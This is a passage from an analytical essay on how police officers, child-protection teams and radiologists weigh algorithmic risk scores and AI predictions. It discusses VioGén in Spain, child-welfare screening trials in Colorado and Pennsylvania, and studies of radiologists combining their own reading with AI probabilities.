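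The paper's conclusion is partly a reason to preserve officers' discretion, since officers who weigh advice against their own knowledge can catch a system's mistakes. But the same habit can lead them to reject good advice, including advice from a system built to correct their biases, because such a system is useful only when it contradicts them. Discretion also doesn't help when the officer and the system make the same mistake, because the officer has no reason to object. This could easily happen with a system trained on crime records that officers' own patrols helped produce.

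### Explanations as a remedy

The Dutch experiment found no clear evidence that explanations increase officers' trust in advice. Explanations raised trust by 0.13 of a point on average, with a confidence interval from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.40. The experiment was too small to rule out a benefit as large as the effect of advice agreeing with police judgment. Explanations made no difference to trust in advice that fitted police judgment, but added 0.25 of a point when advice went against it, which is when officers may need persuading to accept good advice. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42).

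Officers also had little to learn from the explanations. Most officers can work out for themselves that a robber might flee into the next town. If the system had reported that 12 of the last 20 robbers in the area had done so, an officer who expected the robber to take the highway would have had a reason to reconsider.

In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025) tested fuller explanations on 12 retired Dutch officers and 180 lay people. In each of eight rounds, participants read police notes about an area, chose a place to patrol, saw the system's choice and then made a final decision. Some saw no explanation, and others saw one as text, graphics or both. The explanations included the main factors behind the choice, a similar past case and a confidence score.

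No format made either group better at telling right advice from wrong. The officers who saw both text and graphics rated their trust at 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other officers. They did not make better decisions, and with only 12 officers in four groups, the difference in trust may be due to chance. Among the lay people, the format had no detectable effect on trust.

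The design gave explanations little chance to help. The researchers decided in advance that the system would be right in two of the four rounds where it had good data about the area, and in two of the four where it did not. Checking how much data the system had was sensible, but it would not have helped a participant tell when the system was right.

Selten and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations helped people spot a system's errors, but also research in which explanations persuaded people to follow wrong advice. Higher trust or uptake could therefore mean that officers accept more bad advice as well as more good advice.

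### Forecasts that pass through other hands

Officers in these experiments saw the system's advice directly, but in a police force someone else may pass it on. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) reports a 31-month study of how the Dutch police introduced a crime-prediction algorithm. Intelligence officers had to translate its output for police managers. They began as messengers, became interpreters and ended as curators, gaining influence at each stage. They could not see how the algorithm reached its predictions, so they could not really translate them, and eventually they replaced the predictions with their own judgment.

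The same researchers described a side effect in an earlier paper, *Hotspots and Blind Spots* (2018). As the recommendations came to depend more on the intelligence officers' judgment, police officers became more convinced that the algorithm was objective.

The intelligence officers may have improved the forecasts. One of them might know, for example, that the police had just arrested the burglar behind a cluster of break-ins. But their changes make it hard to tell whether the police are following the algorithm or the intelligence officers. Suppose an algorithm picks ten areas, an intelligence officer swaps four of them for others, and managers send patrols to all ten on the new list. The force would record complete uptake, although the patrols went to only six of the algorithm's choices. If burglaries then fell, nobody would know whether the algorithm's choices or the intelligence officer's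 were responsible. A manager might also accept a colleague's hunch without question because it seemed to come from a computer.

Anyone who passes on a contrary finding should therefore include the original output, mark each change and give the reason for it. The force can then check later whether the changes made the forecasts better or worse, much as Meehl proposed for clinicians who override a formula.

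### A score that officers can only raise

Spanish police use a national system called VioGén to decide how much protection to give women who have reported violence by a partner or former partner. *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados* (Baena, 2026) reports 111,166 current cases. An officer fills in a form about the attack, the man and the woman, marking each risk indicator as present, absent or unknown. A formula then assigns a risk level, which predicts further violence rather than measuring how serious the last attack was.

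*Instrucción 1/2025* (Ministerio del Interior, 2025), which contains Spain's rules for the current version of the system, sets four levels: low, medium, high and extreme. The system does not use machine learning, and its cutoffs do not change as cases come in. In general terms, the instruction leaves the final decision to the officer, who may disagree with the result. However, the detailed rules only provide for raising the level once it appears, based on signs that the form does not cover, and do not provide for lowering it.

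Each risk level has protective measures that the police must carry out. They must also reassess extreme-risk cases within 72 hours, high-risk cases within 7 days, medium-risk cases within 30 days, and low-risk cases within 60 or 90 days, depending on whether a court order is in force.

There is less evidence for the reported 95 percent acceptance rate than its frequent repetition suggests. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) takes the figure from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also relies on a 2014 study, and The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) relies on Eticas. In The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), officials give the same figure, which could come from a new count or the old one. All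 these reports predate the 2025 rules, and the ministry does not seem to have published a rate for the current version of VioGén.

Eticas also treats the finding that 95 percent of scores stayed the same as if it meant that 95 percent of officers left the scores alone. If every officer overruled the system on one score in 20, 95 percent of scores would still stay the same.

### What the acceptance rate hides

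The acceptance rate cannot show whether officers are handing their judgment over to the system, as Eticas concludes, because it does not include what officers thought before they saw the level. Suppose officers privately agree with 80 levels out of 100, consider 10 too high and consider 10 too low. They cannot lower the 10 they consider too high. If they raise five of the 10 they consider too low, the acceptance rate is 95 percent, although they disagreed with 20 levels. The rate would also be 95 percent if they did not defer at all, but agreed with 95 levels and raised the other five.

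Some disagreements may never lead to an override, because officers fill in the form themselves and can redo it as often as necessary before sending the file to the court. An officer convinced that a woman is in danger might mark a doubtful indicator as present, and the formula would then produce the level the officer already thought was right. None of the sources reports how often this happens, but it means the score is not independent of the officer's opinion.

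The killings are a more serious concern. According to The Star, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women since 2007 after police assessed the women with VioGén. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, the system had rated 55 of the women as being at negligible or low risk.

Those 55 deaths do not prove that the system ranks women badly. If 90,000 women at the lower levels each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed, and 10,000 women at the higher levels each had a 6 in 10,000 chance, then on average nine women would die in the larger group and six in the smaller one. The lower levels would account for 60 percent of the deaths, even though the ranking had correctly identified a group at six times the risk. Protection may also have saved women at the higher levels, as intensive care saved pneumonia patients with asthma. To find out whether deference cost lives, investigators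 would have to know in how many of the 55 cases an officer saw signs of danger that the form missed but left the level unchanged.

The names of the levels were misleading, though. The Star reports that about 8 percent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 percent of those rated at low risk later reported further harm. The 2025 rules abolished the negligible level, partly because some of the women in it later suffered serious attacks.

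The new lowest level has a similar problem. The instruction describes "low" as roughly the risk of an average woman in a population of victims. Officers must tell each woman her level, and a woman who hears "low" may believe she is safe. "About average for women who have reported violence" would be clearer to her and to the officer deciding whether to raise the level.

### Outside checks on VioGén

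Eticas audited VioGén without access to the system's code or data. It worked with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of domestic violence, and drew on the experiences of women and lawyers who had dealt with the system. Eticas had offered the ministry a free, confidential audit from the inside, but the ministry never accepted. The Markup describes the published research on VioGén as fairly positive, though critics object that the researchers who did the evaluations work on the system with the government.

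The current version, VioGén-2, dates from October 2024 (Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática, 2025), and the new rules took effect in mid-2025. In another notice from the same ministry, an official says the new version has additional indicators and better calibrated algorithms. Outsiders would need the data to check this.

In October 2026, the regional government of Madrid asked for an urgent review of VioGén's algorithms (López Quiroga, 2026, *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*). It objected that only 1 percent of active cases were rated at high or extreme risk. That share could be too low, but the region would need to know how many of the women rated at lower risk had been attacked again to show it.

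*Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that in November, Spain's transparency council gave the Interior Ministry ten days to hand over the records of technical incidents from both versions. A list of technical faults would not show how often officers were right to raise a level.

The form is about to change again. RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026) reports that the interior minister has announced a new assessment with indicators such as digital harassment and economic control. Borraz (2026) adds in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* that the ministry drew on an analysis of dozens of murders and attempted murders, and that the next government will have to put the new protocol into effect. The formula may therefore come to include some signs that officers now have to add using their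 own judgment. Officers could then accept the score more often because it had improved, without having become more deferential.

### Why the Dutch and Spanish results differ

Part of the contrast comes from what the researchers counted. In the Dutch experiment, the researchers arranged for the advice to contradict police judgment in 162 of the 294 scenarios. The Spanish figure covers all cases, and officers may have agreed with the computer in most of them. The two countries could be compared properly if Spanish officers recorded their own level before seeing the computer's.

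The Dutch and Spanish cases also differ in their defaults. A Dutch officer in the experiment had to pick one of two places, and either choice took the same effort. In Spain the computer's risk level stands unless the officer changes it, and raising it creates work. Moving a case from medium to high, for instance, brings the next reassessment forward from 30 days to 7. Selten and colleagues cite a comparison of similar crime-forecasting systems in which Dutch police treated theirs as a "helping hand", while German officers had less freedom to depart from the predictions. This suggests that an organization's rules can matter more than police officers' general attitude to computers.

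Time pressure may lead Spanish officers to accept the score, because they must complete a first assessment before the woman leaves the station. Eticas cites a suggestion that officers question the system less when their workload is heavier. The ministry could test this by comparing how often officers raise the level on busy and quiet shifts, though it would need to account for differences between the cases.

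Fear of blame could lead an officer either to accept a low risk score or to raise it. An officer who accepts the score can point to the system if the man attacks again. But an officer who fears being blamed for a death also has a reason to raise it, since a superior is unlikely to punish someone for giving a woman too much protection. If officers change only 5 percent of scores, that fear cannot be leading many of them to raise scores, unless their superiors discourage it because of the extra work.

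The lack of a prior view seems to me too easy to overlook.

Dutch officers already know from training and practice how robbers escape. A Spanish officer who has just met a couple may have no firm opinion about whether the man will attack again, and may never find out whether an earlier guess was right. People without a view have little basis for disputing a score. Some of the lay people in Mehrotra and colleagues' study relied on the system because the task was new to them, and 12 said they followed it when the explanation was too hard to check. Spanish officers know far more about violence than these participants, so the comparison is only suggestive, and none of the studies separates this explanation from the effects of defaults, time or liability.

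### Civil servants and psychologists

Selective adherence, in which people follow advice that matches what they already think and discount the rest, also occurs outside the police. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI system's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when these matched their own judgment. As with the Dutch officers, some of this may be reasonable, because a psychologist's judgment is evidence too.

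A practitioner's prior deserves less weight when it rests on a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands. In the second, with 904 participants, people followed advice more readily when it fit stereotypes about a group. The effect did not differ significantly between advice from an algorithm and advice from a human expert, so the problem lay in how people treat advice in general.

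The pattern did not appear when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. Shortly before, a scandal had broken over Dutch authorities' use of an algorithm that discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination, but the experiment did not test this, since all the participants had lived through the scandal. If they are right, training might reduce selective adherence.

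## Risk scores in child protection

We cannot tell from Spain's records whether officers protected women better by accepting VioGén's ratings, because nobody hid the ratings in comparable cases. American researchers have made that comparison with a risk score for children, showing child-protection workers the scores of randomly chosen families and hiding the others. In a Colorado county, the children whose scores the workers could see had fewer hospital visits for injuries afterward, although the workers had not investigated high-scoring families more often.

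American agencies receive about four million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect. They cannot visit every family, so workers decide within minutes which reports to investigate. A missed case can end in a child's death, and a needless investigation can frighten and humiliate a family. Grimon and Mills (2026) calculate in *Better Together?* that most California children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had an earlier report that nobody investigated.

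Experience may not help workers much with this choice. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that the staff who screened calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did not find out what happened to the families afterward. Kahneman and Klein would not expect reliable intuition to develop without that feedback.

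### A score built from old records

Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand developed the scores used in Allegheny County and two Colorado counties. The model in the main Colorado trial was trained on about 500,000 records of reported children from 2010 to 2014. It predicts whether the agency will remove the child to foster care within two years, using several hundred facts about the household. Most of its predictive power comes from the family's earlier contact with child protection. Its AUC, the usual measure of how well a model tells the two outcomes apart, is 0.76. The software then sorts children into 20 risk groups, from 1 (lowest) to 20 (highest).

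The model does not use what the caller reports, so a child with no history gets a low score even if the caller describes sexual abuse, which state law requires the county to investigate, and a child with a long history gets a high score even if the caller describes nothing that legally counts as maltreatment. Before the Colorado trial began, workers practiced on examples like these.

This makes the score easier to combine with human judgment than a sepsis alert that partly reflects a nurse's suspicion. A worker knows that the score covers the past and the caller describes the present. But workers could look up nearly all that history themselves, so a team could still count it twice.

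### What the number hides

In the Colorado trial, a score of 1 meant that a child had less than a 0.5 percent chance of removal within two years. A score of 15 meant a 14 percent chance, and a score of 20 meant 48 percent. Going from 15 to 20 raises the score by a third but more than triples the probability. The screen showed the probabilities in a chart at the bottom left, and workers knew that the risk rose unevenly, but Grimon and Mills report that the teams seem to have discussed only the score.

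The same score can also correspond to a different chance of removal in different counties. According to *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026), a child with a score of 20 in Douglas County, also in Colorado, had a 35 percent chance of removal. A worker who moved from one county to the other would need to interpret the same score differently.

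A screen could instead show the sentence "Of 100 children with this score, about 14 entered foster care within two years." For a score of 20, the number would be 48, reminding the team that the agency did not remove the other 52. The screen should also include a note that the figure does not take today's report into account.

Even an accurate probability of removal does not show how much good an investigation would do. In an invented example, 30 of every 100 children like Anna will be seriously injured if nobody investigates. A caseworker already visits these families every week, so investigating all 100 would prevent only two of the injuries. Only 12 of every 100 children like Ben will be seriously injured without an investigation, but nobody is visiting them, so investigating all 100 would prevent eight. A list ordered by risk puts Anna first, although investigations would prevent four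 times as many injuries among children like Ben.

This could easily happen with a score based on past contact with the agency. In the Colorado trial, the county had investigated 30 percent of the highest-scoring children in the year before the new report. In the study of heart tests, Mullainathan and Obermeyer could show that the patients at highest risk gained the most from testing only by comparing hospital shifts.

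### The Colorado trial

The main trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to review new reports and had to agree on what to do about each. Grimon and Mills randomly assigned households to one of two groups. In one group, a team member looked up the household's risk score after the team had heard the report. In the other, the team member used the same software but saw no score. Households that were reported again stayed in the same group. The teams could ignore the score, but their notes show that they looked at it in at least 73 percent of cases.

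The analysis covers 4,681 children. To measure harm, Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records, which the model's developers had been unable to use. They counted six kinds of visit, starting 30 days after the report: emergencies and other high-priority visits, injuries, visits that better care could have prevented, exposure to drugs or alcohol, injuries from assault or self-harm, and visits in which a doctor recorded maltreatment.

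Visits for injuries fell from about 17 per 100 children to about 13, a reduction of 21 percent (p = 0.068). The other five kinds of visit fell too, but none of the six reductions was significant at the 5 percent level. Grimon and Mills combined the six kinds, equally weighted, into a harm index. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower when teams could see the score (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial were 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than the other children.

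The index result is weaker than its p-value suggests. Grimon and Mills had registered the six outcomes in advance, but not how they would combine them. They report that four other ways of combining them give p-values from 0.045 to 0.10. A programming error also overwrote the random assignment of 238 children, whom Grimon and Mills left out. A later attempt to fix the error moved 80 children from the group without scores to the group with scores. Under the least favorable assumption about those 80, the reduction in the index is 0.041 and no longer significant (p = 0.10).

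The largest effect was on the most severely harmed children, and Grimon and Mills had not registered that analysis either. The share of children in the worst 1 percent of the index fell from 1.5 percent to 0.6 percent, or about 20 fewer children. Index values in this group ranged from 2.6 to 29 standard deviations above the average. If they averaged five, the drop in the number of these children would alone account for 0.044 of the 0.05. The score may therefore have helped protect about 20 children in great danger and made little difference to the rest. A result that depends on so few children could also be partly due to chance.

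Grimon and Mills found no detectable change in how often people reported the children again or the agency removed them, though the trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals. Overall, the evidence that the score helped is promising but not strong. Many critics had feared that the score would do harm, and the evidence that it did not, on average, is considerably better.

### Fewer injuries without more investigations

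Whether or not they could see the score, the teams investigated about 30 percent of the children. They also investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate, and seeing the score hardly changed this. An earlier draft reported that teams with the score became slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring families. That difference disappeared when Grimon and Mills excluded 544 children whose cases went to an overflow team that did not use the score.

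If the county had measured uptake by how closely decisions matched the score, it would have concluded that the software had no effect. Grimon and Mills argue that the teams chose better among children with similar scores. Two results support this. When teams could see the score, the children they decided not to investigate later suffered less harm, by 0.06 standard deviations, though this was significant only at the 10 percent level. Investigators also found injuries in about 11 percent of the children they visited when teams could see the score, compared with 6 percent when teams could not see it. The investigators did not normally see the score themselves, so it probably did not lead them to search harder.

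The proposed explanation is that the score summarized a long, disorganized history, which left the team more attention for the new report. A team might ask whether a parent's drug use had started again instead of searching old files for when it began. The teams' notes partly fit this explanation. Notes written with the score were more likely to contain words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" (up 4.3 percentage points, p = 0.039), and words about siblings and custody (up 4.1 points, p = 0.059). The reductions in harm were also concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

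The notes are weak evidence, though. The list of time words included "history" and "past", which a team might write more often simply because the score is about history. Grimon and Mills also cannot rule out that seeing any number at all reminded teams to think about the family's past.

Another piece of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They drew 1,000 random groups of children from the trial and found that overall harm fell most in the groups where harm fell most among the children whom teams did not investigate. For each drop of 1 standard deviation among those children, overall harm fell by 0.72. But those children made up 70 percent of the sample, so their outcomes carry the same weight in the overall average. Arithmetic alone would produce a figure of about 0.7, even if the choice of whom to investigate affected no one.

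The explanation also depends on investigations preventing a good deal of harm, since sending investigators to the right children helps only if the visits protect them. The trial did not test separately whether they do.

### Following the score alone

The trial could not include a group in which the score alone determined whom the county investigated, because state law requires some investigations and forbids others regardless of a family's history. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores.

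Suppose, for simplicity, that the teams investigated exactly 30 percent of the children at every score. The two methods would then have sorted 100 children as follows.

| | Among the 30 highest scores | Not among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Teams investigated** | 9 | 21 |
| **Teams did not investigate** | 21 | 49 |

For the 9 and the 49, both methods lead to the same decision, so the hospital records show the outcome. For the 21 whom only the teams investigated, Grimon and Mills assumed that skipping the visit would have done no harm, an assumption that favors the score. For the 21 whom only the score would have selected, they tried a range of guesses about how much a visit would have helped.

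Even with this generous assumption, children did slightly better when teams could see the score and make their own decisions than they would have if the county had simply followed the score, unless a visit had an implausibly large benefit. But the difference was not statistically significant, so the claim in the paper's summary that people and the algorithm together "would outperform" the algorithm alone is too confident. A safer conclusion is that there is no sign the county would have gained by following the score.

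A less drastic policy would keep the teams but require an investigation of every child with a score of 20. When teams could not see the score, the children at that level whom they did not investigate later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so the rule might have protected some of them. When teams could see the score, the figure was only 0.1 (p = 0.07 for the difference). These teams apparently found most of the endangered children in this group without the rule, and without investigating more of the group.

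### Northampton County

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a different pattern from a trial covering 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny saw the usual records for every case and a risk score for some. When supervisors saw the score, the agency provided more services for the highest-risk children and placed more of them in foster care. Little changed for children at lower risk. People later made fewer new reports of maltreatment.

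In Northampton, workers acted more often when the score was high, as a designer would expect, and the outcome improved. If reports fell because maltreatment fell, this suggests high-risk children there also had much to gain from more action. The Colorado teams may have had less room to improve in that way because the county already knew so many of its high-scoring families. The two trials also involved different decisions, since the Colorado teams chose whom to investigate and did not decide on foster care.

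The two results are also hard to compare because the outcome measures differ. A new report requires somebody to notice a child and call. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a neighbor or teacher might have reported, so more placements could reduce reports even if some were unnecessary. In the Colorado trial, hospital visits for injuries fell by 21 percent, while new reports fell by only about 5 percent, a drop that could easily be chance. Hospital records for the Northampton children would help show how much safer they were.

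### Counties where little changed

Douglas County tested a score of the same kind, but its trial is less conclusive. Grimon and Mills report that teams with the score spent slightly less time on each case, and that investigation rates changed somewhat. The pandemic disrupted the trial. The researchers had also randomized by team and day instead of by family, so a family without a score could come back a month later and get one. These problems left the trial with too little data to detect effects on the children.

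The Douglas trial shows in unusual detail how workers talk about a score. Eiermann and colleagues transcribed recordings of 41 team meetings covering 207 reports, some with the score and some without. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly disregarded those in the middle. When a score differed from their own view, they tended to explain it away, often by pointing out that the model relied on old events and left out the context. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the team's decision.

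This resembles selective adherence, but the workers were right that the model leaves out the new report. Whether they discounted the score too much depends on what happened to the children, which the transcripts don't record. The workers had no objection to the software on principle, but they had already made up their minds, and the score came without reasons, so they had little cause to reconsider.

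*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports another modest effect in a large western county. Because of a technical limitation, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. When they could see the score, teams investigated fewer low-risk families and more often chose a less intrusive kind of investigation. Decisions about high-risk families did not change, and the effects faded after the first few months.

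Showing workers a risk score has no single predictable effect. Workers have used it to do more for high-risk children, to leave low-risk families alone, or to choose differently among children with the same score. A county that wants one of these results will have to test whether the score produces it, and keep testing after workers have got used to the score.

### A glitch in Allegheny County

Allegheny County introduced its score in August 2016. The first version used one model to predict a new report about the child and another to predict removal, and it showed workers the higher of the two scores. If the removal score was 18 or more, the screen labeled the case a mandatory investigation, though a worker could close it with a supervisor's approval.

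The county later discovered that its software had been miscalculating some inputs. Database queries had returned zeros for events that had happened, so a family with several earlier reports might appear to have none. Most of the scores were correct or nearly so, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen, to study how workers responded to wrong scores in real cases.

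Workers investigated 66 percent of the cases the screen labeled mandatory, but 57 percent of those it labeled mandatory by mistake. The difference was larger when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have had a higher score and about 30 percent of the others. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Outside the highest scores, they investigated overestimated cases about as often as correctly scored ones.

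The workers may not have noticed the errors. They still had the caller's account and the county's original records, which contained the events missing from the score. A worker who read the file and gave the score only some weight would investigate more of the underestimated families simply because their files looked worse. People can compensate for a faulty score if they have the underlying information and time to read it. But these workers had learned to screen calls before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

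They found that before the county introduced the score, workers investigated 58 percent of the families who would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterward they investigated 71 percent. If the label had caused the increase, workers would have investigated closer to 58 percent of the families who should have had the label but didn't because of the glitch. Instead, workers investigated them about as often as the families with the label. Using the software may have taught workers which parts of a file to worry about, or the glitch may have affected too few families to show a difference.

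De-Arteaga and colleagues also consider what would have happened if the screen had shown the inputs behind each score. A worker who had just read about three earlier investigations might have noticed a zero in that field and reported the fault. But workers who saw a neat summary might also have decided they didn't need to open the file, and then nobody would have seen the missing events. A county could try to avoid that risk by showing the inputs only after the worker has read the records.

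### Removal as a stand-in for harm

The scores predict whether the agency will remove a child, but workers want to know what will happen to the child. Removal is therefore a proxy label, as the cost of care was in the software that underestimated the needs of Black patients. If an agency removes children too readily from one kind of family, a model trained on its decisions will rate such families as dangerous. Checking the ratings against later removals will confirm them if the agency keeps behaving the same way. The data also have a selective-labels problem, because the agency will rarely remove a child whose family it has not investigated.

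In Northampton, access to the score led to more foster-care placements for high-scoring children. If the county later trained a new model on those records to predict removals, some of the removals in the data would have happened because of the old score, and the new model would learn to repeat that score's effect. This is a feedback loop like the one in police patrol data. The county could limit it by recording whether workers had a score when they made each decision.

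The developers chose removal because the alternatives in the agency's data were worse. According to Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), the county dropped new reports as a target outcome in December 2018 and kept removal. The county's human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that a high score for new reports could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect. For example, an angry former partner can generate new reports by calling the hotline every week but has no power to remove a child. Grimon and Mills also describe removal as one of the firmer signs of serious concern available to an agency, although it still depends partly on the agency's discretion.

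A better defense is that the scores also predict harm that the agency did not record. Among the Colorado children whose scores workers could not see, those with higher scores later had more of the hospital visits counted in the harm index. The pattern was similar across the main racial, ethnic and income groups. So the model had learned more than the agency's habits. Part of the objection remains, because some of those visits may reflect poverty rather than maltreatment. A family without a regular doctor may take a child with asthma to the emergency room, and the index counts that visit as a sign of possible neglect.

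### Poor families and Black families

Allegheny's model used records of public welfare, mental-health and addiction services, and the criminal justice system, along with earlier child-protection cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues note the concern that this could penalize families for asking the government for help. Suppose two mothers have the same problem with alcohol, but one goes to a county clinic and the other pays a private therapist. The county's records show a risk factor only for the first mother, so her family may get the higher score even though both children are in the same danger.

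De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers investigated families who qualified for the mandatory label at similar rates in rich and poor neighborhoods. This is reassuring about the workers, but it does not address the concern that the records make poor families more likely to get such a score.

Past removals may also reflect racial bias. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan in which calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. A model trained on such decisions can learn the bias even if it does not use race, because other records, such as earlier investigations, differ by race. In its first years, Allegheny's model flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for mandatory investigation, according to Carnegie Mellon University findings reported by the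 Associated Press.

The developers reply that the score should in fairness be compared with what workers did before they had it. Before Allegheny introduced the score, reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about white children. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the investigation gap then narrowed by 3.3 points, and the gap in removals within three months by 1.7 points, or about half. Two of the three researchers have long worked on such models, and one of them, Vaithianathan, led the development of this one, so independent confirmation would be valuable. The study also compares periods before and after the score was introduced, which is weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

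This is compatible with the finding about disproportionate flags, because workers did not follow every flag. In a later version of the paper on the glitch, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova report that disparities were substantially smaller when workers made decisions with the score than they would have been if decisions had followed the score alone. But they found no effect on disparities compared with the period before the score, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues, using data up to 2020, found a reduction.

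NCCPR (2019), an advocacy group, objects that agencies should not claim success for narrowing the gap by "ensnaring more white children in the system." The objection has some basis. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that after the score came into use, the investigation rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. A county could close the gap by investigating everybody, so a smaller gap is an improvement only if the added investigations protected children and the dropped ones were unnecessary. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that both kinds of error became less common for Black and white children. But they counted an investigation as correct if it led to a removal, so their result relies on the same disputed label.

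The Colorado trial avoids that problem by using hospital records, but it included only 170 Black children. Without the score, teams were about 43 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, and with the score the gap almost vanished. Some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, and the change was not significant in the version of the analysis that Grimon and Mills had registered in advance. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink by half or more, but none of these changes was significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four together because of a software error.

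Baron and colleagues likewise found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in Northampton. The trials therefore provide little evidence that showing workers a score makes their decisions more unequal, but they do not establish that it makes them fairer. Workers in these trials could also ignore the score. Grimon and Mills estimate that if the Colorado county had automatically investigated the highest-scoring 30 percent, it would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than its workers did on their own. They found no sign that the additional investigations would have prevented more harm to those children than the teams did when they could see the score and decide for themselves.

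## Experiments on showing confidence and uncertainty

In the Colorado trial, child-protection teams saw a score from 1 to 20 and seldom discussed the probability behind it. A system can also show uncertainty as a probability, a word such as "possible", a range or a short list of answers, or it can give no answer. Researchers have tested most of these displays on doctors or members of the public, with mostly disappointing results. In a large experiment, radiologists were no more accurate on average when they saw probabilities, even though the probabilities were more accurate than most of the radiologists.

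### Probabilities for radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 Stanford patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI system's predictions, or with both. Each radiologist worked under all four experimental conditions, and some read the same patients again after a break of at least two weeks. The predictions came from CheXpert, a program trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays, which gives a probability for each medical condition. Before starting, the radiologists studied 50 examples of its output and answered questions about the instructions.

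Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues had five experienced chest specialists read every case. They counted a condition as present if the average probability the specialists gave it was above 50 percent. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with the five specialists.

By that standard, the AI system had an AUC of 0.85 and beat 78 percent of the radiologists. Optimally combining its predictions with a radiologist's own reading would have given an AUC of 0.88. Seeing the predictions shrank the gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the system's by 18 percent, but it did not improve their accuracy on average. The clinical history, which the system did not use, reduced their average error by 4 percent.

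Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The predictions helped when the system gave a condition a very low probability, and when the radiologist had been unsure. They did harm when the system's probability was in the middle of the scale, and when the radiologist had been confident that the condition was absent. A prediction that agreed with a confident radiologist would have changed little, so the harm probably came from predictions that moved radiologists away from a correct reading.

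### Too little weight, counted twice

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how the radiologists combined the two sources:

log-odds after seeing the AI = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × evidence from the AI

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of a ratio: how likely the system is to give this prediction if the condition is present, divided by how likely it is to do so if the condition is absent. An ideal reasoner would give this evidence and the radiologist's own reading a weight of 1 each, after removing from the AI's evidence anything the reading already included. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

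Suppose 10 percent of patients have a condition, and a radiologist gives one patient a 10 percent chance of having it. An AI system shows 30 percent because of a faint shadow. The radiologist has already seen the shadow and knows from the patient's history that it is an old scar, so the right answer is still 10 percent. A radiologist who treated the system's number as new evidence and gave it full weight would move to 30 percent. With the estimated weights, the radiologist moves to about 17 percent.

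In this example, giving the AI too little weight limits the damage from counting the shadow twice. Telling radiologists to trust the system more would correct the underweighting but make the double counting more harmful. Agarwal and colleagues show that if radiologists' only mistake were underweighting the AI, its predictions could never make their decisions worse, so any harm from an accurate system comes from the double counting.

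They conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, a hospital should give most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the system alone. This may be too pessimistic about practice, because the radiologists had only a short introduction to the system, and 48 percent of them improved with it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists who used a system for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12 percent by the second year.

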